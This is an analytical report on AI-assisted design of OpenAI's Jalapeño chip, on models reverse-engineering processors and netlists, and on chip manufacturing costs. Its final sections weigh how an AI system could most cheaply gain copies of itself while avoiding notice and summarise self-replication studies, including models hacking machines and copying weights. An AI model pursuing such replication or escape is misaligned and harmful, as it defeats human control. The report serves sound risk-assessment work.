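OpenAI's Jalapeño is the clearest case of a lab's models helping to design a chip that runs the lab's models, and OpenAI has published more about it than Google has about AlphaEvolve's circuits. Jalapeño is a large inference chip made in one of TSMC's 3-nanometre processes, with 216 gigabytes of fast memory and a rated power of 700 watts. Up to 2,048 of the chips can work on one network. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design itself.

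Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work and co-authored AlphaChip, told an event held by the software company Synopsys that his engineers start agents, "hundreds of them", to work overnight on verification, timing and area, according to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*. In timing work, for example, a signal might need 1.1 nanoseconds to cross a circuit whose clock allows only 1. An agent reads the log, finds the path that is too slow, changes the settings of the design tools and runs them again. An engineer could do this too, but not for hundreds of runs at once.

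This kind of help also lets engineers revise a design later. They have to repeat many checks after each change to the RTL, so they normally have to stop making large changes well before the deadline. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live report from a chip conference, notes that the team made major changes to Jalapeño up to the day it froze the RTL. Faster checking probably made that possible, and may have helped more than any single circuit improvement.

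OpenAI's most exact figures are for area. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that AI assistance made the vector units 8% smaller and the matrix units 10% smaller. A vector unit applies one operation to a whole row of numbers, and a matrix unit does the bulk multiplying and adding. OpenAI also told them that the AI-assisted blocks had better timing and power than the initial ones, but did not specify the exact conditions. ServeTheHome lists a 56% gain over a human baseline on a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers, but does not make clear whether the gain was in speed, power or area.

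These figures are more impressive if the human design was already good. A 10% saving is ordinary on a first draft but would be remarkable on a circuit that specialists had worked on for months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claimed something close to the latter in October 2025, when he described taking "components that humans have already optimized" and letting a model search for further improvements (Briefly, *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*). He also said human designers would have needed weeks to find the optimisations. On that account, the models mainly saved time, and a team with a longer schedule could have found the improvements itself.

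OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the finished chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as the Nvidia systems in the comparison. Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory but did not run the full set themselves. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the fairer comparison. Jalapeño beat Rubin's published results on work per unit of power and roughly matched them on cost. These results can't show how much the AI-assisted circuits contributed, because the chip also has newer memory than the older Nvidia systems and a layout that moves data around less.

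Samples of the chip were running GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark in June 2026 at the clock speed and power planned for production. OpenAI's engineers later demonstrated the model producing a token every 1.2 milliseconds, or about 830 per second. That model may not have helped design the chip, since OpenAI credits only "earlier generations" of its models with helping.

Shan and colleagues go further and name GPT‑5.6 Sol as an example of the models used to design the chip. The dates make this unlikely for the first version. OpenAI taped out Jalapeño in November 2025, and *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) is dated seven months later, 26 June 2026. Laboratories do use models before releasing them, but OpenAI would have had to be using this one well before the tape-out for it to affect the design. The model could have helped with the revised version of the chip, which was in the factory by August 2026, or with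 Jalapeño's kernels, which OpenAI's coding agent Codex helps to write. OpenAI uses its latest models for this second kind of work, optimising and programming the chip.

### Nine months or sixteen?

OpenAI's most widely repeated claim is that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, describes this as cutting typical development timelines in half. Shan and colleagues instead count about 16 months from the first hiring to the same tape-out. The two figures don't conflict, because they start from different events:

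| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins hiring the team, and design work starts | Shan and colleagues |
| Late 2024 | The team has an architecture concept | ServeTheHome |
| About February 2025 | The first RTL, counting back nine months from tape-out | ServeTheHome |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | Shan and colleagues |
| June 2026 | Samples are running GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark | OpenAI |
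| During 2027 | Production grows, with most of the output late in the year | Shan and colleagues |

So the nine months exclude the period in which architects decided what to build. OpenAI also overstated the claim in the headline points of its June announcement, which used the phrase "from design to production in nine months". The nine months ended at tape-out, when volume production was still more than a year away.

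A fair comparison measures both development times from the same starting point. Futurum Group considers 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out fast for an advanced accelerator. Jalapeño took about a year from its concept in late 2024, so it saved roughly six to twelve months. That is still a large saving, and Shan and colleagues call the 16-month cycle "extremely fast".

AI help can explain only part of it. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* points out that Broadcom reuses much of its own logic from one custom chip to the next. A team that reuses a tested network connection doesn't have to design or verify it from scratch. Broadcom also had a packaging method ready from its work on Google's TPUs. OpenAI credits its models, but also Broadcom's expertise and the close cooperation between OpenAI's own hardware and software teams. Because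 this was OpenAI's first chip, it did not have to stay compatible with an older one.

The design also changed after the first tape-out. By August 2026 a revised version was in the factory, with about 25% better performance per watt. Chip companies often make such revisions, and they are not a sign of failure. But a team can reach its first tape-out sooner by leaving improvements for the next version, so counting only the time to that point favors teams that postpone work.

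### What a smaller block means for the whole chip

Savings of 8% and 10% apply to particular blocks, and the rest of the chip stays the same size. OpenAI has not published how much of the die (the piece of silicon itself) each block occupies. Suppose the matrix units fill 30% of it and the vector units 15%:

```
matrix units:  30% of the die x 10% saved  =  3.0%
vector units:  15% of the die x  8% saved  =  1.2%
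whole die                                     4.2% saved
```

With these assumed shares, the die shrinks by 4.2%. If the blocks filled only 20% and 10%, the saving would be 2.8%.

Saving a few per cent of a chip's area can matter more when the chip is already close to the largest size a factory can print. Tom's Hardware estimates from photographs that Jalapeño's main die measures about 840 square millimetres, close to the 858 it gives as the limit for a single exposure. If the die is that size after a saving of 4.2%, it would otherwise have measured about 877 square millimetres and would not have fitted. The estimate is too rough to prove this, but it is consistent with OpenAI's account that the smaller circuits let the team fit more computing power into the chip.

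The team could also have used the saved space to add 11% more matrix units, because each one is 10% smaller. The extra units would speed up reading a user's prompt, where arithmetic is the bottleneck. They would help much less with writing the answer one token at a time, because memory speed is the main limit there.

### Design agents for sale

A company without its own frontier model can buy design agents from the firms that already sell it EDA software. Synopsys announced its Autopilot platform in September 2026 and planned to make it generally available by the end of the year. The platform has seven specialised agents that work alongside a customer's own models and data, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026). Synopsys's rival Cadence announced the ChipStack AI Super Agent for design and verification in February 2026,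 and Siemens has added agents to its verification software Questa One, according to the references in *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026).

These are vendors' descriptions of their own products, and the low scores on Build-A-Chip-Bench give some reason to doubt "autonomously" in particular. A commercial agent could do better with a customer's data and an engineer correcting it, but then it wouldn't be working autonomously. The vendors do have the advantage of owning the tools that chip companies already use to check their designs, so their agents can work inside a process that engineers trust.

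Ricursive Intelligence, a startup founded by AlphaChip's lead researchers Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, wants to automate all of chip design and create a loop in which AI designs better chips, which are then used to build better AI. This is still a goal, and AlphaChip is limited evidence that it can be reached, because AlphaChip automates just one step of physical layout. The founders also now have a commercial interest in AlphaChip's reputation. In their reply to critics, they raised a similar concern about Markov, who had held a senior position at Synopsys.

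### The missing comparison

No company has published a comparison of the same whole chip designed with and without AI help, mostly because nobody wants to pay to design an advanced accelerator twice. Existing comparisons cover single blocks, and companies choose which ones to announce. If agents tried to improve fifty blocks and succeeded with two, an announcement about the two would be accurate but misleading.

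Futurum Group suggests watching whether OpenAI's second chip, which OpenAI says is already "deep in development", reaches tape-out faster than its first, Jalapeño. Either result would be hard to interpret, because the team will have gained experience and can reuse much of Jalapeño, but the second chip may also be a more ambitious design. Comparing companies has similar problems. Shan and colleagues note that Meta and Microsoft have worked on accelerators for much longer than OpenAI with less success, but the companies differ in staff, suppliers and goals as well as in their use of AI.

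A company could afford a smaller experiment in which two groups of engineers design the same block in the same number of weeks, but only one group has agents. It could then publish the area, speed, power and number of bugs for both designs. Repeating this for ten blocks, chosen in advance, would show the agents' value better than another record tape-out. The company could also report how many of the agents' proposed changes reached the finished chip and how many hours engineers spent checking the rest.

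Openly published processor designs offer another way to test the claims, because outsiders can inspect them, unlike Jalapeño's matrix units. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that it was applying its approach to AMD's hardware and that GPT‑6 Astra had improved RISC‑V processor cores. With a published core, outsiders could run the original and improved versions through the same tools, and give human engineers the same amount of time to try to match the model.

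## Can a model reverse-engineer the chip it runs on?

OpenAI's engineers gave their models the code for the Jalapeño blocks they wanted to improve. Without such code, a model would have to reverse-engineer the finished chip. Models can now do useful parts of this work on small chips and on chips that people have connected to the models' tools, but a deployed model normally can't access the accelerator it runs on.

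### What a deployed model can observe

An agent's commands usually run in a sandbox, a closed-off workspace on an ordinary server. The model's weights are on accelerators elsewhere, which receive text and send text back. The agent can look up the server's processor and memory, but this gives it no information about the accelerators.

In *ProcReverser*, Lyu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used agents to study unfamiliar processors on circuit boards, which the agents reached over a network. The program that coordinated the agents ran on a separate Windows computer with an Intel processor, and the language model behind them, GLM-5.3-Flash, ran on the servers of its developer, Zhipu AI. The agents learned a good deal about the boards but nothing about the chip that ran the model.

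An agent could time its own model's replies, but the delay also depends on the network, the length of the reply and how many other users are waiting. The agent might notice a change, but it could hardly work out a circuit from these timings. To learn more, it needs someone to connect an accelerator to its tools. OpenAI did this for Jalapeño, and anyone with an open-weight model can let it run experiments on the GPU it runs on.

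An agent can reverse-engineer a chip to three depths. It can study the chip's behaviour by timing programs or trying undocumented instructions. It can learn enough to write software that runs well on the chip. Or it can try to recover the physical circuit, which requires pictures of the chip's layers or a netlist (a list of the circuit's components and connections) from another source.

### Learning from behaviour

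Two processors with the same instruction set can differ a lot inside, for example in how many return addresses they can keep in a short internal list. If a program nests more subroutine calls than the list can hold, some returns become slower. Lyu and colleagues' agents wrote a program that nested calls more and more deeply and timed the returns. On two simulated processors, the slowdown began at depths of about 7.65 and 15.75, and the agents correctly concluded that the lists had 8 and 16 entries.

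The researchers wrote 26 questions of this kind, chosen because the answers affect Spectre attacks, which extract secrets from traces of work that a processor started early and then discarded. The agents designed the experiments, wrote and repaired the test programs, and interpreted the results. They answered correctly in 65 of 80 attempts on the XuanTie C910, a commercial processor, and in 83 of 100 on a simulated one. On another commercial chip, the SiFive P550, they reached full or partial conclusions on 23 of the 26, but there was no answer key to check them against.

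The C910's design is public, so the model may have seen parts of it in training. The test on the simulated processor is better evidence because the researchers changed the processor's settings and hid them from the agents.

Most of the success came from how the researchers organised the work. A single agent was right in only about 18% of attempts. Dividing the job among a designer, a reviewer, a programmer, a troubleshooter and an analyst raised this to about 70%, but used roughly four times as many tokens. The rest of the gain came from requiring the agents to record in advance which comparison would settle the question.

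One experiment shows why the rule helped. The agents had to find out whether a simulated processor fetches data before a program requests it. Reading memory in order took 6.91 cycles per step and reading it in shuffled order took 15.78, which suggests early fetching. Without the rule, the agents repeated the timing test three times and concluded that the processor fetched data early. With the rule, the software flagged that they had skipped a planned measurement of whether the cache already held data the program had never accessed. It almost never did, and the processor's early fetching was in fact switched off.

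All of these targets were general-purpose processors. Much of the comparable work on Nvidia's GPUs concerns SASS, the machine code they execute, which Wan, Tan and Tian (2026) describe as largely undocumented. The research framework *EoSS* extracts instruction descriptions from data inside Nvidia's software tools and then runs the instructions on real GPUs. It covers seven GPU generations, with 443 to 1,239 kinds of executable instruction in each.

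The open-source tool *basalt* works out the instruction format for Nvidia's consumer Blackwell GPUs by changing one bit at a time in their 128-bit instructions. In an addition that stores its result in register 5, flipping bit 16 changes the destination to register 4, so that bit must be part of the destination's number. This method doesn't need a language model. A model could write the search program, but the program would still get its answers from Nvidia's tools and the hardware.

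Such answers can still be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. On these GPUs, 21 bits of each 128-bit instruction control scheduling, including how long to wait before the next instruction. In basalt's test, waits of one, two or three cycles gave wrong results with no warning, while a wait of four gave the right one. When basalt's checker first examined 250 of Nvidia's own GPU programs not used to build it, it reported 6,593 errors, all false alarms. The false alarms stopped only after thirteen corrections. An AI system that inferred a chip's rules from a limited set of examples would need the same kind of test on code it had not seen.

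### Writing software for an unfamiliar chip

*Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026) describes Apple's Neural Engine, the accelerator in iPhones and recent Macs, as among the most widely deployed and least documented. Apple lets developers use it only through a software layer that decides which chip does the work. In early 2026, a programmer known as maderix found a way around that layer. A disclosure in the series that began with *Inside the M4 Apple Neural Engine, Part 1* describes the work as a collaboration between maderix and Claude Opus 4.6, "working as a pair", but doesn't specify what each contributed.

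The pair learned about the hardware mostly by timing it. Apple advertises 38 trillion operations per second for the M4 chip's Neural Engine. In *Inside the M4 Apple Neural Engine, Part 2*, maderix measured about 19 trillion for both 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. The engine converts 8-bit numbers to 16 bits before calculating, so the shorter format reduces memory traffic but doesn't speed up the calculation. Apple appears to have followed an industry convention of counting each 8-bit operation as two.

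They estimated the size of the on-chip memory in a similar way. Multiplying two square matrices with 2,048 rows requires 24 megabytes for the inputs and the result, and the engine performed 5.7 trillion operations per second. With 4,096 rows, the multiplication requires 96 megabytes, and the speed fell to 4.0 trillion, evidently because the data no longer fitted in the on-chip memory. maderix puts the capacity at about 32 megabytes, though these two measurements alone are consistent with any capacity between 24 and 96.

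Some readers of the series reasonably distrusted an analysis written with AI, but others can easily repeat hardware measurements. *Orion* (Kumaresan, 2026) confirmed the earlier findings on a larger M4 chip and added 14 restrictions, bringing the list to 20. One is that a program with several outputs returns them in alphabetical order by name, so a programmer who assumes another order gets wrong data and no error message. Using these rules, Kumaresan trained a 110-million-weight language model on the Neural Engine for 1,000 steps in 22 minutes, although Apple's software doesn't support training there.

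Details like these make it hard to move AI software from one accelerator to another. The same calculation ran about three times as fast on the Neural Engine when the programmer wrote it as a convolution, an operation from image processing, instead of a matrix multiplication. Most AI software is tuned for Nvidia's GPUs and their programming system, CUDA. Running it on another chip requires finding that chip's equivalent optimizations for each kernel.

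OpenAI relied largely on Codex to write kernels for the Jalapeño chip. OpenAI calls the chip a blank-slate design, so public code contained no kernels for it. Shan and colleagues report that each kernel has hand-tuned code in Gluon, OpenAI's kernel language, and that some run to about 3,000 lines. Engineers took part in the early kernel work, and a more powerful internal version of Codex later did more by itself.

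The clearest test involved another company's model, DeepSeek's R1, which uses a memory-saving form of attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones. OpenAI had no kernels for this form until it prepared the chip for SemiAnalysis' benchmark, when Codex wrote them without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers. R1 then solved school mathematics problems about as accurately as it does on Nvidia's chips. The team also ran Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. At some settings throughput more than doubled in under two weeks, though Shan and colleagues do not separate Codex's contribution from the engineers'. As a joke, OpenAI also had Codex port the video game Doom to the chip, where it ran at 36 frames per second.

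Codex had far better access than an outsider would. OpenAI's engineers had designed the chip and could explain it. They also had a simulator that predicted its speed to within 5%, and tracing tools that recorded what each part was doing. The work on Jalapeño is therefore strong evidence that a model can program a new accelerator when its designers help, but weaker evidence that a model could do so when the chip's maker wants to keep it closed. Shan and colleagues suggest that CUDA's advantage is "potentially dead", but their tests don't fully support that claim. They used older models and short, single-turn tasks, and they acknowledge that longer conversations would put more strain on the software.

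Porting also requires a compiler that translates kernels correctly. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes using AI to write fuzzers for AMD's and Nvidia's GPU compilers. Fuzzers are programs that feed a compiler large amounts of random code and check for wrong results. A few days of fuzzing with Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $1,000, and having many agents read the compiler code cost more. One of the bugs would corrupt data only about 1% of the time, and random testing would probably have missed it.

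An AI system's ability to get itself running on whatever accelerators are available matters more to the worry about reproduction than its ability to recover a circuit. A system that could do this would have little need to know how the accelerators' gates are wired, and it would not need a chip factory.

### From a netlist back to readable logic

Recovering the physical circuit starts with getting a netlist, which lists the chip's gates and the connections between them. A laboratory can in principle extract one by opening the package, removing the chip's layers one at a time and photographing each with an electron microscope. Software then joins the pictures, identifies the gates and traces the wires. A company that integrates or manufactures someone else's design may already have the netlist and can skip these steps.

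A netlist is enough to copy a circuit but not to understand it. In the netlist of the multiply-and-add unit, the gates have meaningless names and no labels showing which ones belong to the multiplication. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) describes LOCA, a system that uses agents to turn such gates back into compact RTL.

LOCA first finds groups of one-bit memories that belong together, such as the 32 bits of the total. For each group, it extracts all the logic that determines the group's next value and gives it to a separate agent. The agent writes a shorter version in Verilog, and a formal tool either proves that it matches the gates or returns an input for which it fails. Other agents then combine the proven pieces, with another proof after every change, so a wrong answer from an agent can make the result longer but not incorrect.

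Because a gate-by-gate copy would also pass the proof, Efe and colleagues measured how much shorter the result was:

```
R = 1 - (logic operators in the answer / logic operators in the netlist)
```

An answer with 30 operators for a netlist with 300 has an R of 90%. A recovery counted as successful if the proof held and R was above 60%.

By this standard, LOCA succeeded in 88 of 119 runs, while models given the whole netlist in one prompt succeeded in 7 of 152. LOCA succeeded at least once for 17 of 21 combinations of model and design, compared with 6 for whole-netlist prompts. No human analyst took part in the runs, and the median cost with Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, was under a dollar. An earlier version recovered a 570-gate multiply-and-add unit with no logic operators left over.

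The advantage was smaller on five designs that the researchers had not used to develop LOCA. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on these in 13 of 15 runs with LOCA and in 36 of 50 replies without it. So a strong model can often read a circuit of about 600 gates without help, but it fails completely on some circuits.

Memory of public code explains some of the unaided successes. Sonnet recovered a public serial controller from the whole netlist in four of five attempts. After the researchers changed the controller's behaviour in four places, Sonnet returned only gate-level copies in all five attempts. Haiku with LOCA recovered the changed version in all three runs, which is good evidence that it was working from the gates rather than from memory.

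Designers can try to protect a netlist. Rearranging the gates without changing their function barely helped, since LOCA still succeeded in 35 of 39 runs. Adding gates that work properly only with a secret key was more effective. GPT-6.1-sol guessed the right key in 69 of 120 replies, but someone without a working chip or the original design could not tell which guesses were right.

*RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recovered equivalent RTL for all 30 circuits in a 2022 contest set. When the automatic tools failed, a language model chose further experiments. In one circuit, it found that a sum of 511 counted as 511 but a sum of 512 counted as −512, so the circuit had to be treating the sum as a signed 10-bit number. RTLREX handles only circuits without memory, so it could recover the multiplication and addition in our unit but not the stored total.

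Both systems start with a complete and correct netlist. A netlist reconstructed from photographs may have missing or misread wires, and LOCA would then prove that its RTL matches the faulty netlist.

### Rebuilding a circuit from its pins

An agent can also try to replace a circuit without seeing its gates. In *ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents send signals to the pins of a simulated circuit, observe the outputs and try to build a netlist that behaves the same way on every clock cycle. The 18 circuits came from open-source projects and included four AI accelerators. Each of the six agents had six hours per attempt. In half of the trials, the agents knew only the width and direction of most pins, and in the other half they also had a description of what the circuit and its pins do.

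Only 102 of 648 attempts, or 15.7%, passed every hidden test. The success rate was the same with and without the descriptions. Without them, the agents identified the exact type of circuit in 183 of 324 attempts, but only 44 of those passed every test. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised one circuit as an attention accelerator, but its design failed all 138 tests. One of its designs for a network circuit failed only because the model had never tried one special address.

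GPT-6 Astra produced the best result, which is much more impressive than the average. It rebuilt that attention accelerator, called ITA, in all three attempts with a description. ITA's core has about 256,000 cells, and one of the rebuilt versions beat the original on combined power, area and delay. Without the description, two of its three designs came close, passing 133 and 137 of the 138 tests. ITA's code is public, so GPT-6 Astra may have remembered part of it. The benchmark supplied the circuit's memories ready-made and checked the result with tests rather than a proof.

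A deployed model couldn't repeat this on its own accelerator, even if it were allowed to run programs there. Gou and colleagues' agents could set every input and read every output on each cycle. In a finished accelerator, most blocks connect only to other blocks inside the chip, so running a program reveals only their combined effect.

### How large is the gap to a modern accelerator?

Nvidia gives 208 billion transistors for its Blackwell GPU, which is no longer its newest design. The recovered circuits are tiny in comparison:

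| Circuit | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply-and-add unit, from its netlist (Efe and colleagues) | 570 gates | 1 of 1 run, earlier version of LOCA |
| Serial interface controller, from its netlist (Efe and colleagues) | 4,909 gates | 1 of 4 runs |
| Part of an Intel 80386 processor, from its netlist (Efe and colleagues) | 20,794 gates | 1 of 2 runs, earlier version of LOCA |
| ITA attention accelerator, from its pins (Gou and colleagues) | about 256,000 cells | 3 of 3 attempts by GPT-6 Astra with a description |
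| Nvidia Blackwell GPU | 208 billion transistors | no public case |

A simple gate takes roughly five transistors, and ten per cell is a generous allowance for ITA, whose cells include one-bit memories:

```
80386 part:  20,794 gates  x  5  =  about 104,000 transistors
ITA:         256,000 cells x 10  =  about 2.6 million transistors

208 billion / 104,000            =  2 million
208 billion / 2.6 million        =  80,000
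```

These ratios exaggerate the difficulty because much of an accelerator is memory made of identical cells, and engineers copy the same processing core many times. If the GPU consisted of 150 identical cores, an agent would have to recover only one, but that core would still have about 1.4 billion transistors, more than 500 times as many as ITA. LOCA's approach of dividing a netlist among parallel agents might help with circuits closer to that size. But its final proofs cover the whole design, and Efe and colleagues report that these proofs limit the size of circuit it can handle.

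Even a perfect netlist would not be enough to make the chip. It records the gates and their connections, but not the materials, temperatures and sequence of steps the factory used. Another factory would also need its own layout. The recovered logic is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses or borrowing ideas than for making copies.

### What the law allows

US law permits a good deal of reverse engineering. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 protects the layout of a chip's layers for ten years, but it lets people reproduce that layout to teach, analyse or evaluate the ideas in it. They may also use what they learn in a new chip if its layout is original. The boundary can be hard to judge. AMD defended one of its chips by citing its own long and expensive design work, but a jury found that it had infringed a rival's layout, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in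 *Brooktree v. AMD* (1992).

The Act covers a circuit's layout but not its function. If an agent recovered the circuit's RTL and EDA software generated a new layout from it, that layout might be different enough to be lawful under the Act. The new chip could still infringe a patent, because a patent covers an invention regardless of how the maker arrived at it, including by reverse engineering.

Whether reverse engineering a chip violates trade secret law depends mainly on how someone obtained the chip or its netlist. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 does not count reverse engineering in itself as improper means, so a company may generally study a chip it bought on the open market. A factory employee who gave a customer's confidential netlist to an AI agent could be liable, even if the agent did the same work.

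Contracts can restrict reverse engineering that the law otherwise allows. Many software licences prohibit it, which affects work on the silicon less than work on instruction formats and drivers, because work on formats and drivers often relies on the manufacturer's own tools. A person who lawfully buys a GPU may therefore be free to photograph its circuits but still break a licence by reverse-engineering the software that came with it.

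## What separates a finished design from a working chip?

Turning a finished layout file into a working chip requires a factory that agrees to manufacture it, cooperation from several companies, a lot of money and about a year. This is true whether the file comes from engineers, an AI agent or reverse engineering. OpenAI's schedule for Jalapeño shows how long this takes for a customer with plenty of money, experienced partners and AI help.

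### From layout file to data centre

A foundry has to share its process design kit before anyone can lay out a chip for its process. The kit is a set of files that specify what the foundry's machines can print and how its transistors behave. SkyWater publishes these files for its 130-nanometre process, so Hsu's agent could lay out a processor without anyone's permission. TSMC gives the files for its newest processes only to customers and partners who sign confidentiality agreements. An agent without those files can't produce a layout that TSMC could print, even if it has the RTL for an excellent accelerator.

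After tape-out, the layout becomes a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one printing step. A leading-edge chip needs dozens of masks, and industry estimates usually put the cost of a full set in the tens of millions of dollars. The customer pays this before receiving any chips, and pays at least part of it again if the design contains a mistake. Lithography machines then project the patterns onto the wafer. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest layers, so anyone who wants to build a leading-edge factory has to deal with it, although chip designers never do.

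A fast accelerator also needs stacks of chips called high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and Shan and colleagues think Samsung probably supplies Jalapeño's memory. TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS, mounts the memory and the processor on a shared base. Jalapeño's package also includes a small die for network connections. The November 2025 tape-out covered this whole assembly. OpenAI designed the chip to be usable even if a few cores or memory channels have manufacturing faults.

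Shan and colleagues report that nine months after tape-out, the team had spent only three months working with actual chips. Making the masks and wafers and packaging the chips must therefore have taken about six months. Agents that work overnight can't shorten this time by much, because a wafer goes through hundreds of steps in a fixed order. A design error that requires new silicon adds months for the same reason.

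The remaining steps involve more suppliers but less waiting. Jalapeño needs boards and racks from Celestica, and ordinary server processors to control it. AI models help most with the software. In eight days, OpenAI's team went from running a large model within a single system to running it across a full rack.

Electricity supply is harder to speed up. At 700 watts each, a thousand Jalapeño chips draw 0.7 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. Shan and colleagues report that power limits OpenAI more than budget or floor space does, and that some operators build gas turbines beside their data centres because of delays in connecting to the grid. Axios reports that OpenAI wants its custom chips to power 10 gigawatts of computing by 2029.

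Broadcom expected Microsoft and other partners to start using the first Jalapeño chips commercially before the end of 2026, 13 months after tape-out. Most of the production is due late in 2027, about two years after tape-out. Even if OpenAI's models had eliminated the nine-month design phase, getting from the first RTL to large-scale production would still have taken about two years.

### What a leading-edge chip costs

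TSMC does not publish its prices, so the available figures are press reports. PhoneArena's *Move to 2nm process node will have TSMC raking in the dough* gives $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer, the generation Jalapeño uses, and $30,000 for a 2-nanometre one. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* puts the 2-nanometre price at about twice that of a 5-nanometre wafer. With the estimate of 840 square millimetres for Jalapeño's main die, we can work out roughly what the silicon costs:

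```
area of a 300-millimetre wafer      =  about 70,700 square millimetres
whole dies per wafer, after edges   =  about 60
$20,000 / 60                        =  about $330 per die
if only half of the dies work       =  about $670 per working die
```

A thousand working dies would take 33 wafers and cost under $700,000, excluding memory and packaging. A well-funded startup could easily afford that, but the fixed costs are far larger. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) cites a Taiwanese newspaper, Commercial Times, which put the cost of developing a single 2-nanometre chip at $725 million.

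Sources disagree about what that figure covers. TechNode's *tsmc nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to 30000* (2025) cites the same newspaper but describes the $725 million as the cost of bringing the 2-nanometre process itself into production. This seems unlikely, because TSMC spends several billion dollars a year on research. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* suggests that the sum covers a platform with several chips, which is more plausible. A single accelerator on an older process should then cost less, though probably still hundreds of millions of dollars if the design is as ambitious as Jalapeño.

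Having the money also doesn't guarantee a production slot. TechNode reported in June 2025 that Apple, AMD, Qualcomm, Google and others had already booked TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity. An unknown buyer ordering 33 wafers would compete with customers who buy thousands every month.

### Why copying weights is cheaper than making chips

An AI system seeking to run more copies of itself can use existing machines. In mid-2026, Clark described in *Import AI 467* the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that an H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, should rent for over $250,000 a year if it could run a human-level software engineer. Patel puts that at 15 times the current price, which implies a current price of about $16,700 a year, or $1.90 an hour. Renting a working H100 for a year therefore costs less than having one 3-nanometre wafer processed from blank to finished, and $725 million would rent about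 43,000 H100s for a year.

Copying a model's weights takes little time and costs almost nothing. A model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 54 gigabytes and takes about seven minutes to send over a gigabit connection. A trillion-weight model at one byte per weight takes a little over two hours. Running the larger model would require at least 13 H100s, which cost around $217,000 a year to rent, far less than a chip project. So a model that could design something like SMOL-32, or even Redwood, would gain far more copies of itself by renting hardware than from its own chip design.

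Making chips becomes more attractive if rented and stolen machines are hard to get. Patel expects computing to become more expensive as models become more capable, because each GPU will generate more revenue. Higher rental prices would improve the case for making chips, but they would also increase competition for foundry capacity and memory. A chip project takes a year or more and requires contracts with companies that ask questions, so it is a poor choice for a system trying to avoid notice. It makes more sense for a system that already controls a large business and is planning several years ahead.

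### Can models copy themselves onto other machines?

Researchers have tested this digital route much more thoroughly than the hardware one. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (December 2024) told two open-weight models to replicate themselves on a computer they were already using. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 produced a working separate copy in nine of ten trials, and Meta's Llama 3.1 in five. Neither model refused. In one failed trial, the agent shut down the server that was running its own model because it suspected a conflict.

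The title overstates what the experiment showed. The models had permission, the files and a machine powerful enough to run a second copy, so the task was mainly to install and start software. An AI system acting on its own would first have to get its weights and another machine, and then keep its copy running.

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* separately tests these abilities: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computers, installing a copy on a new machine, and staying there without people regaining control. The best of the first seven models tested succeeded at least once in ten attempts on more than half of the tasks in 15 of 20 task families. All seven models failed an identity check of the kind financial companies use, and they had trouble keeping copies running. One success in ten is a generous standard, since a real attempt would probably alert someone long before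 the tenth try.

Scores have risen quickly since then. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute still considered real-world success unlikely, because a model would have to complete all the stages in sequence without detection. It also found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, though that finding depends partly on what counts as spontaneous. In a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate when their assigned work came under pressure and they had access to a cluster of machines.

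In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, combined breaking into a machine and installing a working copy in a single test. The researchers, from the nonprofit Palisade Research, instructed the models to do both. Success rose sharply from one model generation to the next:

| Model | Released | Working copy, excluding refusals | Working copy, all runs |
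|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |

The Claude and GPT models copied the weights of an open-weight Qwen model because they had no access to their own. The test did not include stealing the weights of a guarded commercial model, a step that isn't needed to copy an open-weight model. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single GPU, copied itself in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. In one demonstration it produced a chain of three copies on machines in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

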